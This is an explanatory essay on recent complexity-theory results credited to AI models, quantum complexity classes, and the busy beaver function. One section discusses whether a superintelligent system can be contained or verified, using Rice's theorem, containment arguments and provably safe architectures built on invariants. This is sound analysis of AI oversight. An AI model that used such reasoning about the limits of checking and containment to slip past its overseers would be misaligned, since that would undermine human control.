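Here exp(z) means eᶻ, and Ω means "at least some constant times". If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is natural, Anthropic's bound equals n raised to the power (ln n)^{1/3}. The exponent grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but slowly. It passes n³ when n is about 530 billion and n¹⁰ only when n is about 10⁴³⁴. OpenAI's bound passes n¹⁰ only when n is about 10⁴³⁴³. The true complexity of the permanent may well be exponential.

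Both bounds hold over every field whose characteristic isn't 2. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that Anthropic's paper also proves a superpolynomial bound for a polynomial that adds up the Hamiltonian cycles of a network. This bound holds over every field, including those of characteristic 2. The paper also claims that the same bounds apply to circuits that only approximate these polynomials.

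Aaronson read the two papers the next day and cautiously outlined how they work. He said both compress or shorten something in a highly nontrivial way and then finish with diagonalisation. He thinks the diagonalisation is how they avoid the natural proofs barrier, but he couldn't yet explain how they avoid an algebraic version of relativisation.

He also pointed out that the papers don't use geometric complexity theory, Ketan Mulmuley's programme, which had aimed at the closely related question of how large a determinant must be to express a permanent. The 2 × 2 permanent equals a 2 × 2 determinant with the sign of one entry changed, but the 3 × 3 permanent already needs a 7 × 7 determinant over the complex numbers. Anthropic's result implies that the required size grows faster than any polynomial.

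### How well the VP ≠ VNP proofs have been checked

Both proofs have Lean versions. Anthropic's Lean version is about 73,000 lines long, for a 70-page paper. It has passed external checks by three independently written programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Anthropic said in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked the proof. A few days after publication, Root.cz knew of no full review by outside mathematicians.

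The machine checks make a faulty step very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the Lean definitions of VP and VNP match Valiant's. A second proof from another company adds some confidence, but Aaronson thinks the two proofs' techniques look very similar, so it adds less than it otherwise would. He treats proofs that come directly from either company as correct unless someone shows otherwise.

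### Why VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply P ≠ NP

VP ≠ VNP was a natural first step because it requires proving less than P ≠ NP. An arithmetic circuit has to produce the right polynomial as a formula, while a Boolean circuit only has to give the right answers on 0s and 1s. For example, x² and x are different polynomials, but they are equal at 0 and 1. A Boolean circuit can also read the individual digits of a number, which additions and multiplications alone can't do. Boolean circuits therefore have more ways to be fast, and ruling them all out is harder.

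Most routes to P ≠ NP would also have had to include this step. In 2000 Peter Bürgisser showed that if VP = VNP over the complex numbers and the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, then every problem in NP has polynomial-size Boolean circuits. So if the hypothesis is true, any proof that SAT needs circuits larger than polynomial size would also prove VP ≠ VNP.

The implication doesn't go the other way, and the difference between Boolean and arithmetic circuits is only part of the reason. VNP is about counting, and counting solutions can be hard even when it's easy to decide whether one exists. If the rows of a matrix stand for people and the columns for jobs, with a 1 wherever a person can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent is the number of ways to give each person a different job that they can do. No fast method for counting these assignments is known, but a standard polynomial-time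 algorithm decides whether there is at least one. So even a proof that Boolean circuits can't compute the permanent efficiently wouldn't show that P ≠ NP.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

In October 2026, the day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, OpenAI published an improved upper bound on the number of multiplications needed to multiply large matrices. The textbook method takes n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries may themselves be matrices, so his method can be applied repeatedly, reducing the total to about n²·⁸¹. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest number that such exponents can approach. Decades of work had lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.3712, according to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026). OpenAI lowered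 it to 9/4, or 2.25.

Researchers outside OpenAI have reworked that upper bound. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) replaced a central tool in OpenAI's proof and proved the bound over every field. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* gives an explicit algorithm, which OpenAI's proof did not.

The paper of 24 November claims that ω is exactly 9/4. It gives the lower bound

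n^{9/4} / 2

for the number of multiplications and divisions, with additions and subtractions free. For n = 1,000 this is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion for the textbook method.

This surprised experts much more than the upper bound had. The product has n² entries, so ω must be at least 2, and in 55 years nobody had proved more than that. The best earlier lower bounds were about 3n², which doesn't raise the exponent. Many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that ω = 2. He had been sceptical, but he had never expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, because both require ruling out every possible algorithm.

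The proof uses element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. It can be solved by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. For example, 3, 1, 4, 1 becomes 1, 1, 3, 4, which puts the two 1s side by side. According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the argument starts from networks that do this for many separate lists. If ω were below 9/4, the algebraic identities behind the faster multiplication would make it possible to merge these networks so that they share parts. Repeated merging would produce a network smaller than the proven minimum for checking the lists, which is a contradiction.

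Accounts differ on how much of this OpenAI has formalised in Lean. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reported on 25 November that the formal version leaves out circuits with division. Kasanmascheff later wrote that the formal theorem about the exponent includes division, but that OpenAI hasn't formalised the exact bound for each n. An audit using three proof checkers accepted the version without division. As of 26 November, nobody seems to have published an outside assessment of the proof. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) builds on the lower bound and lists it as an assumption.

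In September the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun posted a preprint arguing that ω = 2 over every field, which contradicts OpenAI's claim. If OpenAI's Lean statement means what it appears to mean, Sun is wrong.

### The superlinear bound for Boolean circuits

The matrix paper contained a result that OpenAI hadn't announced. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Williams noticed that it implies a lower bound for ordinary Boolean circuits. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, element distinctness needs at least

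n(log n)ᵃ

gates for some constant a > 0. This grows faster than any fixed multiple of n. All the earlier bounds of this kind, such as 3.1n, were linear. As recently as October, *Short Point Lists* had treated a superlinear bound as a goal even for circuits of logarithmic depth, which are a special case. Williams said that researchers had regarded the problem as a black hole since the early 1970s.

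This bound is less firmly established than the one for matrices. The Lean files don't fully cover it, and a separate preprint stating the bound, dated 4 December, had not been peer reviewed. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), citing an article in New Scientist, reports that Zamir found OpenAI's text long and confusing but is sure that the result is correct, because getting from the formalised part to the circuit bound takes little extra mathematics.

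Even so, this is far from a proof of P ≠ NP. Sorting solves element distinctness with roughly n log n gates, or about 20 million for an input of a million bits, so no lower bound for this problem can be much higher than that. A proof of P ≠ NP through circuits would need a lower bound for SAT, or another problem in NP, that eventually exceeds every polynomial, including n² and n¹⁰. Nobody has proved a bound as high as n¹·⁰¹ on general circuits for any problem in NP. The natural proofs barrier also still applies to any argument that would work for most functions.

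### How experts rate the prospects

Opinions depend mainly on whether people expect the November methods to carry over from arithmetic to Boolean circuits. Aaronson felt that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far" after seeing the matrix result and OpenAI's lower bound for the Fourier transform, which was published the same day and nearly matches a new algorithm. He admits that he doesn't know whether a proof will take a week or a year. Root.cz reports that several of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, the multidimensional tables behind matrix multiplication. If so, the companies have a general tool to try on other problems. Williams likewise describes the circuit argument as a completely new framework for thinking about the limits of computation, although he can't yet say precisely how it works.

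Others are more cautious. Zamir thinks the circuit bound may matter more than anything else OpenAI's models have proved, but puts the chance of anyone settling P versus NP at perhaps 5 per cent, up from 1 per cent. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that the VP ≠ VNP proofs could bring a solution closer, but that a solution would probably need new approaches, according to РБК-Україна. Fortnow repeated on 3 December that he doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime.

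The past few months support Aaronson's view, because by the end of November researchers had claimed proofs of lower bounds that looked hopeless in June. But those results are either about arithmetic circuits or are Boolean bounds only slightly above linear. Nobody has announced a proof for either of the two easier problems that Fortnow proposed in June. Proving one of them, a quadratic lower bound for SAT, would be more informative than proving the other, because it would show that the new methods can prove limits on how fast an ordinary computer can solve an NP-complete problem.

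## What an answer to P versus NP would say about quantum computers

A proof that P ≠ NP would show that no classical computer can solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, but a quantum computer might still be able to. A proof that P = NP would mean that both kinds of computer can, but quantum computers might still be faster at something else. The two questions are linked because a quantum computer can do anything a classical one can, so P lies inside BQP. That leaves three possibilities:

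| Case | Can quantum computers solve SAT in polynomial time? | Is BQP larger than P? |
|---|---|---|
| P = NP | Yes, and so can classical ones | Unknown |
| P ≠ NP, and NP lies inside BQP | Yes | Yes |
| P ≠ NP, and NP doesn't lie inside BQP | No | Unknown |

### If P = NP

If P = NP, classical computers could factor numbers in polynomial time, so quantum computers would lose their most famous advantage. Aaronson (2018), in *The relativized BQP vs. PH problem (1993-2018)*, points out that any remaining advantage would have to be on problems where a classical computer can't efficiently recognise a solution. One candidate is predicting whether a given quantum circuit will probably output "yes".

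P = NP would make programs that toss coins easy to simulate, but it is not known to do the same for quantum circuits. A program that tosses coins is an ordinary program with an extra input r, the list of coin tosses. Theorists can express the question "do most values of r lead to a yes?" with one "exists" and one "for all". The question therefore belongs to the polynomial hierarchy, which collapses to P if P = NP.

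A quantum algorithm has no random string r that can be fixed in advance, because its randomness appears only at the measurement, after the amplitudes have added up or cancelled. *The Acrobatics of BQP* (Aaronson, Ingram and Kretschmer, 2021) traces many differences between quantum and randomised computing to this fact.

If P = NP, a classical computer could estimate to within 1 per cent how many values of r lead to a "yes". But a quantum amplitude depends on the difference between the number of paths with positive amplitudes and the number with negative ones. With 1,000,000 positive and 999,000 negative paths, the difference is 1,000, while an error of 1 per cent in either count is about 10,000. The computer would need exact counts, and nobody knows whether P = NP would make those easy to compute.

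If BQP lies inside the polynomial hierarchy, then P = NP would imply BQP = P. Nobody has proved that BQP lies inside the hierarchy, and theorists showed in 2018 that no relativising proof (one that works with every oracle) could establish this.

### The forrelation problem

That result uses forrelation, a problem Aaronson invented. Two black boxes, f and g, each assign +1 or −1 to every string of n bits. The task is to decide whether f and g are random and unrelated, or whether each looks random by itself but g tends to have the same sign as the Fourier transform of f.

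To calculate the transform of f at a string y, add up f(x) over all strings x, but flip the sign of f(x) if x and y both have a 1 in an odd number of places. A two-bit example compares a forrelated g with an unrelated one:

| String | f | Transform of f | Forrelated g | Unrelated g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 01 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 10 | +1 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| 11 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |

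Multiplying the transform by g in each row and adding the results gives 8 for the forrelated g and 0 for the unrelated one.

A quantum computer can find this out in four steps, starting with an amplitude of ½ for each string:

1. Query f, which multiplies each amplitude by the value of f. The amplitudes are now ½, ½, ½ and −½.
2. Apply a Hadamard gate to both qubits. This produces the transform of f divided by 4, which here is again ½, ½, ½ and −½.
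3. Query g. With the forrelated g, all four amplitudes become ½. With the unrelated g, they become ½, ½, −½ and −½.
4. Apply the Hadamard gates again and measure. The forrelated g always gives 00, and the unrelated g never does.

A refined version of the quantum algorithm queries f and g together in one superposition, so it needs only one query. For larger random functions, g only partly matches the transform, so the two cases differ in their probabilities and the computer may have to repeat the test. A classical algorithm needs about 2^(n/2)/n queries, or 10¹³ for n = 100.

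### Raz and Tal's oracle

A classical algorithm in the polynomial hierarchy can ask "exists" and "for all" questions about f and g, which makes it much more powerful than one that only makes queries one at a time. Raz and Tal (2018), in *Oracle Separation of BQP and PH*, proved that even these questions aren't enough to solve a slightly altered version of forrelation. With a suitable oracle, BQP therefore contains a problem outside the whole polynomial hierarchy. Theorists had been looking for such an oracle since 1993.

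The proof turns questions in the hierarchy into circuits. It replaces "exists" with an OR gate over all strings y, and "for all" with an AND gate over all strings z. The resulting circuit is enormous but has a fixed number of layers, and its inputs are the values of f and g. The aim is to show that such a circuit can't detect forrelation.

The correlation between any single value of f and any single value of g is only about 1/√N, where N = 2ⁿ is the number of strings. For n = 100, that is about one part in 10¹⁵. The quantum algorithm succeeds because it combines all N² pairs at once with equal weight. Tal had already shown that shallow circuits can't do this. In the polynomial for such a circuit's output, the coefficients on pairs of values add up to only a power of log N, so all the pairs together contribute very little.

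Groups of four or more values could still have revealed the answer. Raz and Tal dealt with them by weakening the link between f and g and treating each value as the sum of many tiny random steps. At each step, the larger groups contribute negligibly compared with the pairs. Because the link is weaker, the quantum algorithm has to repeat its query, but only a polynomial number of times. *IQP circuits for 2-Forrelation* (2026) later showed that even IQP circuits, a restricted type of quantum circuit whose gates can go in any order, are enough to solve the problem.

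### Oracle worlds in which quantum computers go their own way

Raz and Tal's result made it possible to build an oracle with which P = NP but BQP is still larger than P. Aaronson and colleagues put it together from three parts:

- Random bits, which make counting solutions harder than anything in the polynomial hierarchy.
- Answers to counting questions in a code that only quantum computers can read. A forrelated pair of functions means "yes", and an unrelated pair means "no".
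- Plain answers to all NP questions, including questions about the oracle itself.

The plain answers make P equal to NP, but they don't help a classical computer read the code, because forrelated pairs look random to every algorithm in the hierarchy. A quantum computer can read the code easily, so BQP equals the counting class P^#P. To avoid circularity, the construction stores the answer for a program that runs for t steps at an address too long for the program to write down in t steps, so the program can't look up the answer to a question about itself.

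Other oracles produce quite different worlds. In each of them, some plausible implication fails:

| What holds with the oracle | Who built it | What no relativising proof can show |
|---|---|---|
| P = NP, but BQP is larger than P | Aaronson and colleagues | P = NP makes quantum computers easy to simulate |
| BQP contains NP, but P ≠ NP | Aaronson and colleagues | A fast quantum algorithm for SAT implies P = NP |
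| P = BQP, but P ≠ NP | Fortnow and John Rogers | P ≠ NP makes quantum computers faster than classical ones |

These oracle worlds contradict one another, so we can't use them to determine which one resembles ours. They rule out only some methods of proof, and others may succeed. Shamir's theorem on interactive proofs and MIP* = RE each showed that two classes are equal, even though the classes differ relative to some oracles. Nearly all such surprises have come from algebraic techniques for interactive proofs, so oracles remain a reasonable, though not reliable, guide elsewhere.

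Forrelation also has no known use outside black boxes. In Shor's algorithm, the powers of a number provide a periodic function that anyone can calculate. Nobody really knows how to write down explicit functions f and g that would do the same for forrelation, and Aaronson sees no practical consequences for quantum computers.

### If P ≠ NP but quantum computers can solve SAT

A polynomial-time quantum algorithm for SAT wouldn't by itself prove P = NP, because P is defined by ordinary Turing machines. A Turing machine could run the algorithm by calculating its amplitudes, but the known ways of doing that take exponential time. The algorithm and a proof that BQP = P would together prove P = NP. The algorithm and a proof that P ≠ NP would instead show that quantum computers can solve SAT faster than classical ones.

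An efficient quantum algorithm for SAT would break the lattice-based encryption that is meant to resist quantum computers, along with nearly everything else that relies on one-way functions. But it might not solve the problems in the rest of the polynomial hierarchy. If P = NP, the hierarchy collapses because a classical algorithm can do the inner checks, such as whether a proposed smaller circuit computes the same function as a given one. With only a quantum algorithm for SAT, such a check needs a quantum computer. Deciding whether any solution would pass a quantum check is not an NP problem, and nobody knows whether an algorithm for SAT would help to solve it.

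The evidence against this case is the failure to find promising algorithms and the √N bound on black-box search. Aaronson and colleagues stress that no theorem connects the case to older beliefs about classical computing. If randomised classical computers could solve NP-complete problems efficiently, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, which most theorists find implausible. Nobody has derived a similar consequence from an efficient quantum algorithm for SAT without a further assumption, such as that BQP lies inside AM, a class in which a prover convinces a classical verifier by answering one random challenge. Raz and Tal's oracle makes that assumption doubtful.

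### If quantum computers can't solve SAT either

Most researchers expect that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, though proving this would also prove P ≠ NP. Quantum computers would still have Grover's speedup, and they might be exponentially faster than classical computers at factoring and at simulating molecules. But P ≠ NP would not imply an exponential advantage, because P could differ from NP even if a classical computer can simulate every quantum one in polynomial time, as in Fortnow and Rogers's oracle world.

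Proving that BQP is larger than P is a problem of its own. An unconditional proof would also show that P ≠ PSPACE, because BQP lies between the two. A fuller chain shows that it would have to achieve even more:

P ⊆ BQP ⊆ PP ⊆ P^#P ⊆ PSPACE

Proving that quantum computers can efficiently solve problems that classical computers can't (BQP ≠ P) would also prove that P ≠ PP, because PP contains BQP. No one has proved either. A proof that BQP ≠ P wouldn't have to settle P versus NP, unless it showed that a problem in NP, such as factoring, is not in P. Without a proof, the case for quantum speedups depends on oracle results, experiments and long, unsuccessful searches for fast classical algorithms.

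### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

The oracles described so far are elaborate constructions. In the late 1990s Fortnow and Rogers asked whether quantum computers would also beat classical ones with an oracle made of random bits. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that on yes-or-no problems they wouldn't, at least on most inputs, because large quantum speedups need some structure in the input. They reduced this to a question about polynomials. Turturean answered that question in November 2026 in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*.

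If a quantum algorithm makes T queries to a string of bits, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in those bits. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. The conjecture was that a polynomial with low degree, values between 0 and 1 and a reasonable variance must have a bit with substantial influence.

For example, flipping one of 100 bits changes their average by 0.01, so each influence is 0.0001, and the variance is also small, at 0.0025. Multiplying the average's deviations from ½ by ten raises the variance to 0.25 and each influence to 0.01. With more bits and a larger multiplier, the variance could stay at 0.25 while every influence shrank towards 0. But the stretched polynomial's values can't be probabilities, because they already run from −4.5 to 5.5 for 100 bits.

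Turturean proved that if the variance is at least ε and the degree at most d, some bit has influence of at least

(ε/d)⁷

The best earlier bounds for general polynomials shrank exponentially as d grew. The proof gives each bit a weight at every input, chosen so that flipping any set of bits changes the polynomial by no more than the total weight of those bits. For the average of 100 bits, a weight of 0.01 each is enough. Other researchers had shown that a total weight of about d² always suffices for these polynomials. The new part is an inequality, which implies that some bit is influential whenever the total weights are small.

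A classical computer can then imitate the quantum algorithm by reading the most influential bit, substituting its value into the polynomial and repeating until the polynomial is nearly constant. The influences add up to at most 2T at the start, and each reading lowers this total on average, so the process ends soon on most inputs. To get within ε of the right probability on all but a fraction δ of inputs, the computer needs at most (4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴δ⁸) queries. This bound is polynomial, but for T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1 it is about 7 × 10³⁴, which is too large to provide a practical simulation.

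A non-public Anthropic model found the proof while running in the research software of Physical Superintelligence, the start-up where Turturean works. Lean has checked the theorem about influential bits. The step from there to quantum algorithms is the older argument by Aaronson and Ambainis. Specialists have also gone through the proof. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) wrote a simplified account, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, with help from Anthropic's public models but no payment from either company. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives a different proof.

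The theorem rules out superpolynomial savings in queries on most inputs of a yes-or-no problem. Forrelation and Shor's algorithm are both compatible with this. In forrelation, nearly all pairs of functions are unrelated, so a classical program that always answers "unrelated" is right about nearly all of them. Shor's algorithm relies on periodic inputs, which are extremely rare. Of all lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 15, only about 1 in 280 trillion repeats every four places.

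Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that the theorem rules out only a kind of speedup that he and Ambainis had never expected to exist. He was replying to a computer scientist who had announced on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". The theorem doesn't affect simulating physics and chemistry, which generally doesn't involve an oracle. It also doesn't cover search problems, where the answer is a string instead of a yes or no. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed in 2022 that exponential quantum speedups are possible for search problems even with a random oracle.

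For yes-or-no problems, a random oracle no longer offers an easy way to separate quantum from classical computing. Blanc and colleagues explain that proving a quantum advantage on typical inputs with such an oracle would also prove that quantum computers are faster without one, at least for problems whose inputs are guaranteed to meet some condition.

### Quantum proofs and two-message conversations

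The quantum analogue of NP is QMA, the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers a quantum computer can check in polynomial time, given a suitable quantum state. For example, a quantum computer given the state of a material's electrons can check whether the material is magnetic. If the state must be an ordinary string of bits, the class is called QCMA, which contains NP and is contained in QMA.

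The quantum counterpart of P versus NP is the question of whether BQP equals QMA. No relativising proof can derive the answer to one question from the answer to the other. Aaronson and colleagues found an oracle relative to which P = NP but BQP is smaller than QCMA, and another relative to which P ≠ NP but BQP equals QMA.

Quantum states also seem to be more useful than written solutions. In November 2025 John Bostanci, Jonas Haferkamp, Chinmay Nirkhe and Zhandry presented an oracle that makes QMA larger than QCMA. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Reveal the Power of ‘Quantum Proofs’*, their argument uses the fact that anyone can reread a written solution, while measuring a quantum state can spoil it. They showed that for one problem, a reusable solution would make an impossibly hard guessing task feasible.

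In QMA, the prover sends one message and the verifier checks it. More powerful proofs allow a conversation. Alexei Kitaev and John Watrous showed in 2000 that three messages can do the work of any polynomial number, and later research proved that the resulting class, QIP, equals PSPACE. In a November 2026 preprint, Liu (2026), in *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems*, reduces the number to two:

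QIP(2) = QIP = PSPACE

Liu, who according to Aaronson had help from AI, builds on the method of random checks behind Shamir's theorem. Each round replaces a claim about a polynomial with a new one, which is correct if the old claim was and almost certainly false if it wasn't. Liu connects the last round back to the first, where the claim is that the original formula is true. If the formula is true, one can feed in claims so that the output is uniform, with every possible claim equally common. If it is false, correct claims turn into a false one at the connection, leaving too few correct claims for the output to be uniform. The verifier tests for uniformity by sending the prover one qubit from each of many entangled pairs and examining the reply.

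Classical conversations with a fixed number of messages, such as two, can prove answers only to problems in the polynomial hierarchy. If P = NP, a classical computer could solve all of those problems quickly without a prover. By Liu's theorem, two quantum messages are enough for every problem in PSPACE, and some of those problems might remain hard even if P = NP.

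## What undecidability rules out for a superintelligent system

A superintelligent system is a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. If it runs on classical or quantum hardware, a Turing machine with enough time could reproduce everything it does. The system therefore can't solve the halting problem, however capable it is. This argument would fail only if the system used a physical process that no Turing machine can imitate. Penrose thinks human brains use such a process, but nobody has shown that they do.

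Some researchers conclude that nobody can verify an advanced AI, or that language models will always make things up. Whether either conclusion follows from undecidability depends largely on whether it is about one program or all programs.

### What a transformer can compute

Current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass a text through a fixed number of layers and then output the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A longer text gets more computation in each layer, but no extra layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that, if the network's numbers have limited precision, one pass can do no more than a polynomial-size circuit with a fixed number of layers, whose gates can count how many of their inputs are 1. Theorists believe that a single pass cannot do some fairly easy tasks, such as working out the final order of five cups after a long list of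 swaps.

A model that writes out intermediate steps can do more, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. It can write down the order of the cups after every swap, so that each pass deals with only one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a slightly modified transformer can do any task that requires only a single reading of the input and a fixed amount of memory, including tracking the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P. A model with unlimited steps and external storage could imitate any Turing machine, but it couldn't compute anything that a Turing machine can't.

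### Rice's theorem

People who want to check an AI system usually care less about whether it halts than about whether it will ever do something harmful. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that this question is undecidable too. If some programs have a certain property in their behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm correctly decides for every program whether it has that property.

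Suppose someone claims to have a checker that always correctly decides whether a program will ever delete the user's files. For any program p and input x, we can write a new program W that does the following:

1. Run p on x in a simulation that can't touch the real files.
2. If p stops, delete the user's files.

W deletes the files exactly when p halts on x, so we could use the checker's verdict on W to determine whether p halts on x. No program can determine this for every p and x, so the checker can't exist.

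The general proof is almost the same. Let G be a program with the property, and suppose that a program that only loops forever lacks it. Let W simulate p on x and then behave like G. If p stops, W behaves like G and has the property. If p never stops, W does nothing visible and lacks the property. (If the endless loop has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a delete command. It also doesn't cover questions with a time limit, such as whether W deletes anything within its first million steps, because a checker can run W for that long.

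W need not be contrived, because p can be a program that mathematicians care about. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If p tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first exception, a checker would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether W is safe.

### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). They assume that a superintelligence will include a program that can run every program a universal Turing machine can, on inputs that may be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating that program, which they consider infeasible in theory and in practice.

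Rice's theorem is about all programs, but a safety team that needs to check only one fixed program can still face an undecidable problem if that program accepts arbitrary requests. For example, an assistant might obey the request "run this program and, when it stops, wipe the disk". It would then wipe the disk if and only if the user's program halts. A method that could correctly decide, for every possible request, whether the assistant would ever wipe the disk would therefore solve the halting problem.

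This argument shows that nobody can always predict what a general-purpose system will do with a given request, but it doesn't show that the system must be able to wipe the disk. We could build an assistant that runs any program but has no means of wiping disks, and then we wouldn't need to know which programs halt to rule out a wipe.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) claims that computers are inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them. As a general claim, this is false. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n will output n(n + 1)/2, and another program can work that out without doing the additions. The halting theorem rules out only a method of prediction that works for every program. People have no such method either, unless human thought is uncomputable.

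### Building systems whose safety can be proved

Web browsers run programs written by strangers and keep them all away from the user's files, without working out in advance what each one will do. If this barrier has no faults, none of the programs can delete a file. Rice's theorem then poses no obstacle, because it applies only to properties that some of the programs have and others lack.

A checker can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "don't know". It can then be right every time it answers "safe", but it will fail to approve some safe programs. W would be one of them if Goldbach's conjecture is true but the checker can't prove it. For most purposes this is a small loss, since people rarely need to run programs like W.

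*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to show that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a required standard for its inputs. But a designer could start from a finite set of operations with proven alignment and build systems from them whose alignment is also proven. The paper concludes that the guarantee of alignment should come from a system's architecture instead of being added to a finished model. It also proposes that the standard should require every run to end after finitely many steps.

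This answers the objection from undecidability, because a designer needs only one provable system, not a method for judging all systems. But harmless operations can be harmful in combination. Reading a private file is harmless if the contents stay on the computer, and sending an email is harmless if it contains nothing private, but a program that does both can leak the file. The proof therefore needs an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every operation preserves, such as "no private data has left this computer". The invariant then remains true however long the system runs, and nobody has to simulate the run.

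Requiring every run to end doesn't by itself remove the undecidability. Let T be a program that takes a number t, runs a program p for t steps and deletes the user's files if p has stopped by then. T always stops, but asking whether any t would make it delete the files is the same as asking whether p ever halts. Limiting the input's length makes the question decidable because only finitely many inputs remain, though there are about 10³⁰¹ inputs of 1,000 bits.

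The larger difficulties are practical. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, matches its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. AI systems that write long formal proofs could greatly reduce that effort. But the behaviour of a language model depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody has divided it into operations with proven properties. There is also no precise specification of "harm". Melo and colleagues leave this to a separate function that is supposed to capture human values. If that function is wrong, a system could be proven to satisfy it and still cause harm.

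The claim that advanced AI is unverifiable in principle is false, because some designs can be proved safe. Whether anyone can build a system that is both generally capable and provably safe is an open engineering problem that Rice's theorem doesn't settle.

### Finite machines

All real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking their halting problem is decidable. A computer with n bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ configurations. If it takes more than 2ⁿ steps without stopping, it must have repeated a configuration and will loop forever.

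The halting problem is decidable for a machine with finite memory, but deciding it can require an infeasible amount of computation, because even a gigabyte of memory has about 10^(2.4 billion) configurations. An AI system connected to the internet also receives new input and can obtain more storage, so a machine with an unlimited tape is often the more useful model.

A proof can use an invariant to cover all of a machine's configurations at once instead of checking them one by one. Neither Rice's theorem nor the number of configurations rules out a short proof for a particular machine. How often short proofs exist and how hard they are to find are questions about complexity.

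### The busy beaver function

The busy beaver function shows how far such proofs can go for very small programs. Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962. Take all Turing machines with n internal states that use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start each on a tape full of 0s. Some run forever and others stop. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that stops. This one is the winner for two states:

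| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, stop |

It stops on its sixth step and leaves four 1s on the tape, so BB(2) = 6.

No algorithm can calculate BB(n) for every n. If one could, we could decide whether an n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop. Any larger number would also work, so BB(n) must eventually outgrow every function that an algorithm can calculate.

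Mathematicians have nevertheless found the first five values, which are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Allen Brady, who had established BB(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum, but mathematicians proved it in 2024.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which came from an online collaboration whose members mostly had no academic position. There are 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, five-state machines. The proof defines each of a machine's rules only when the machine first uses it, so machines that differ only in unused rules count as one, which leaves 181,385,789 machines. The collaborators wrote programs called deciders, each of which can determine whether the machines in some large family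 halt.

Most of these deciders look for an invariant. Suppose a machine in state A always writes a 1, moves right and stays in state A. At every moment, the machine is in state A, with only 1s between its starting point and its current square and only 0s ahead. No configuration of this kind stops the machine, and each leads to another of the same kind, so the machine runs forever. Proofs that a computer system is safe use the same sort of argument.

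The deciders left 13 machines, each of which needed its own proof. One settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The whole proof is written in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof checker similar to Lean. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly digest of this research, reports that Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate nearly all of it into Lean in July 2026. The proof for the last machine was translated on 25 July.

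### The sixth value and beyond

Nobody knows BB(6). BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, in a copy from 21 November 2026, gives this lower bound:

BB(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8

The notation 10↑↑3 means 10^(10^10), a tower of three 10s, which is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The value of a tower of eight 10s gives the height of a second tower, whose value gives the height of a third, and the value of the third is the bound. According to Quanta Magazine, even the much smaller bound from 2022 has far more digits than there are atoms in the universe.

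The size of the number isn't the only obstacle. One six-state machine, called Antihydra, starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down:

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, ...

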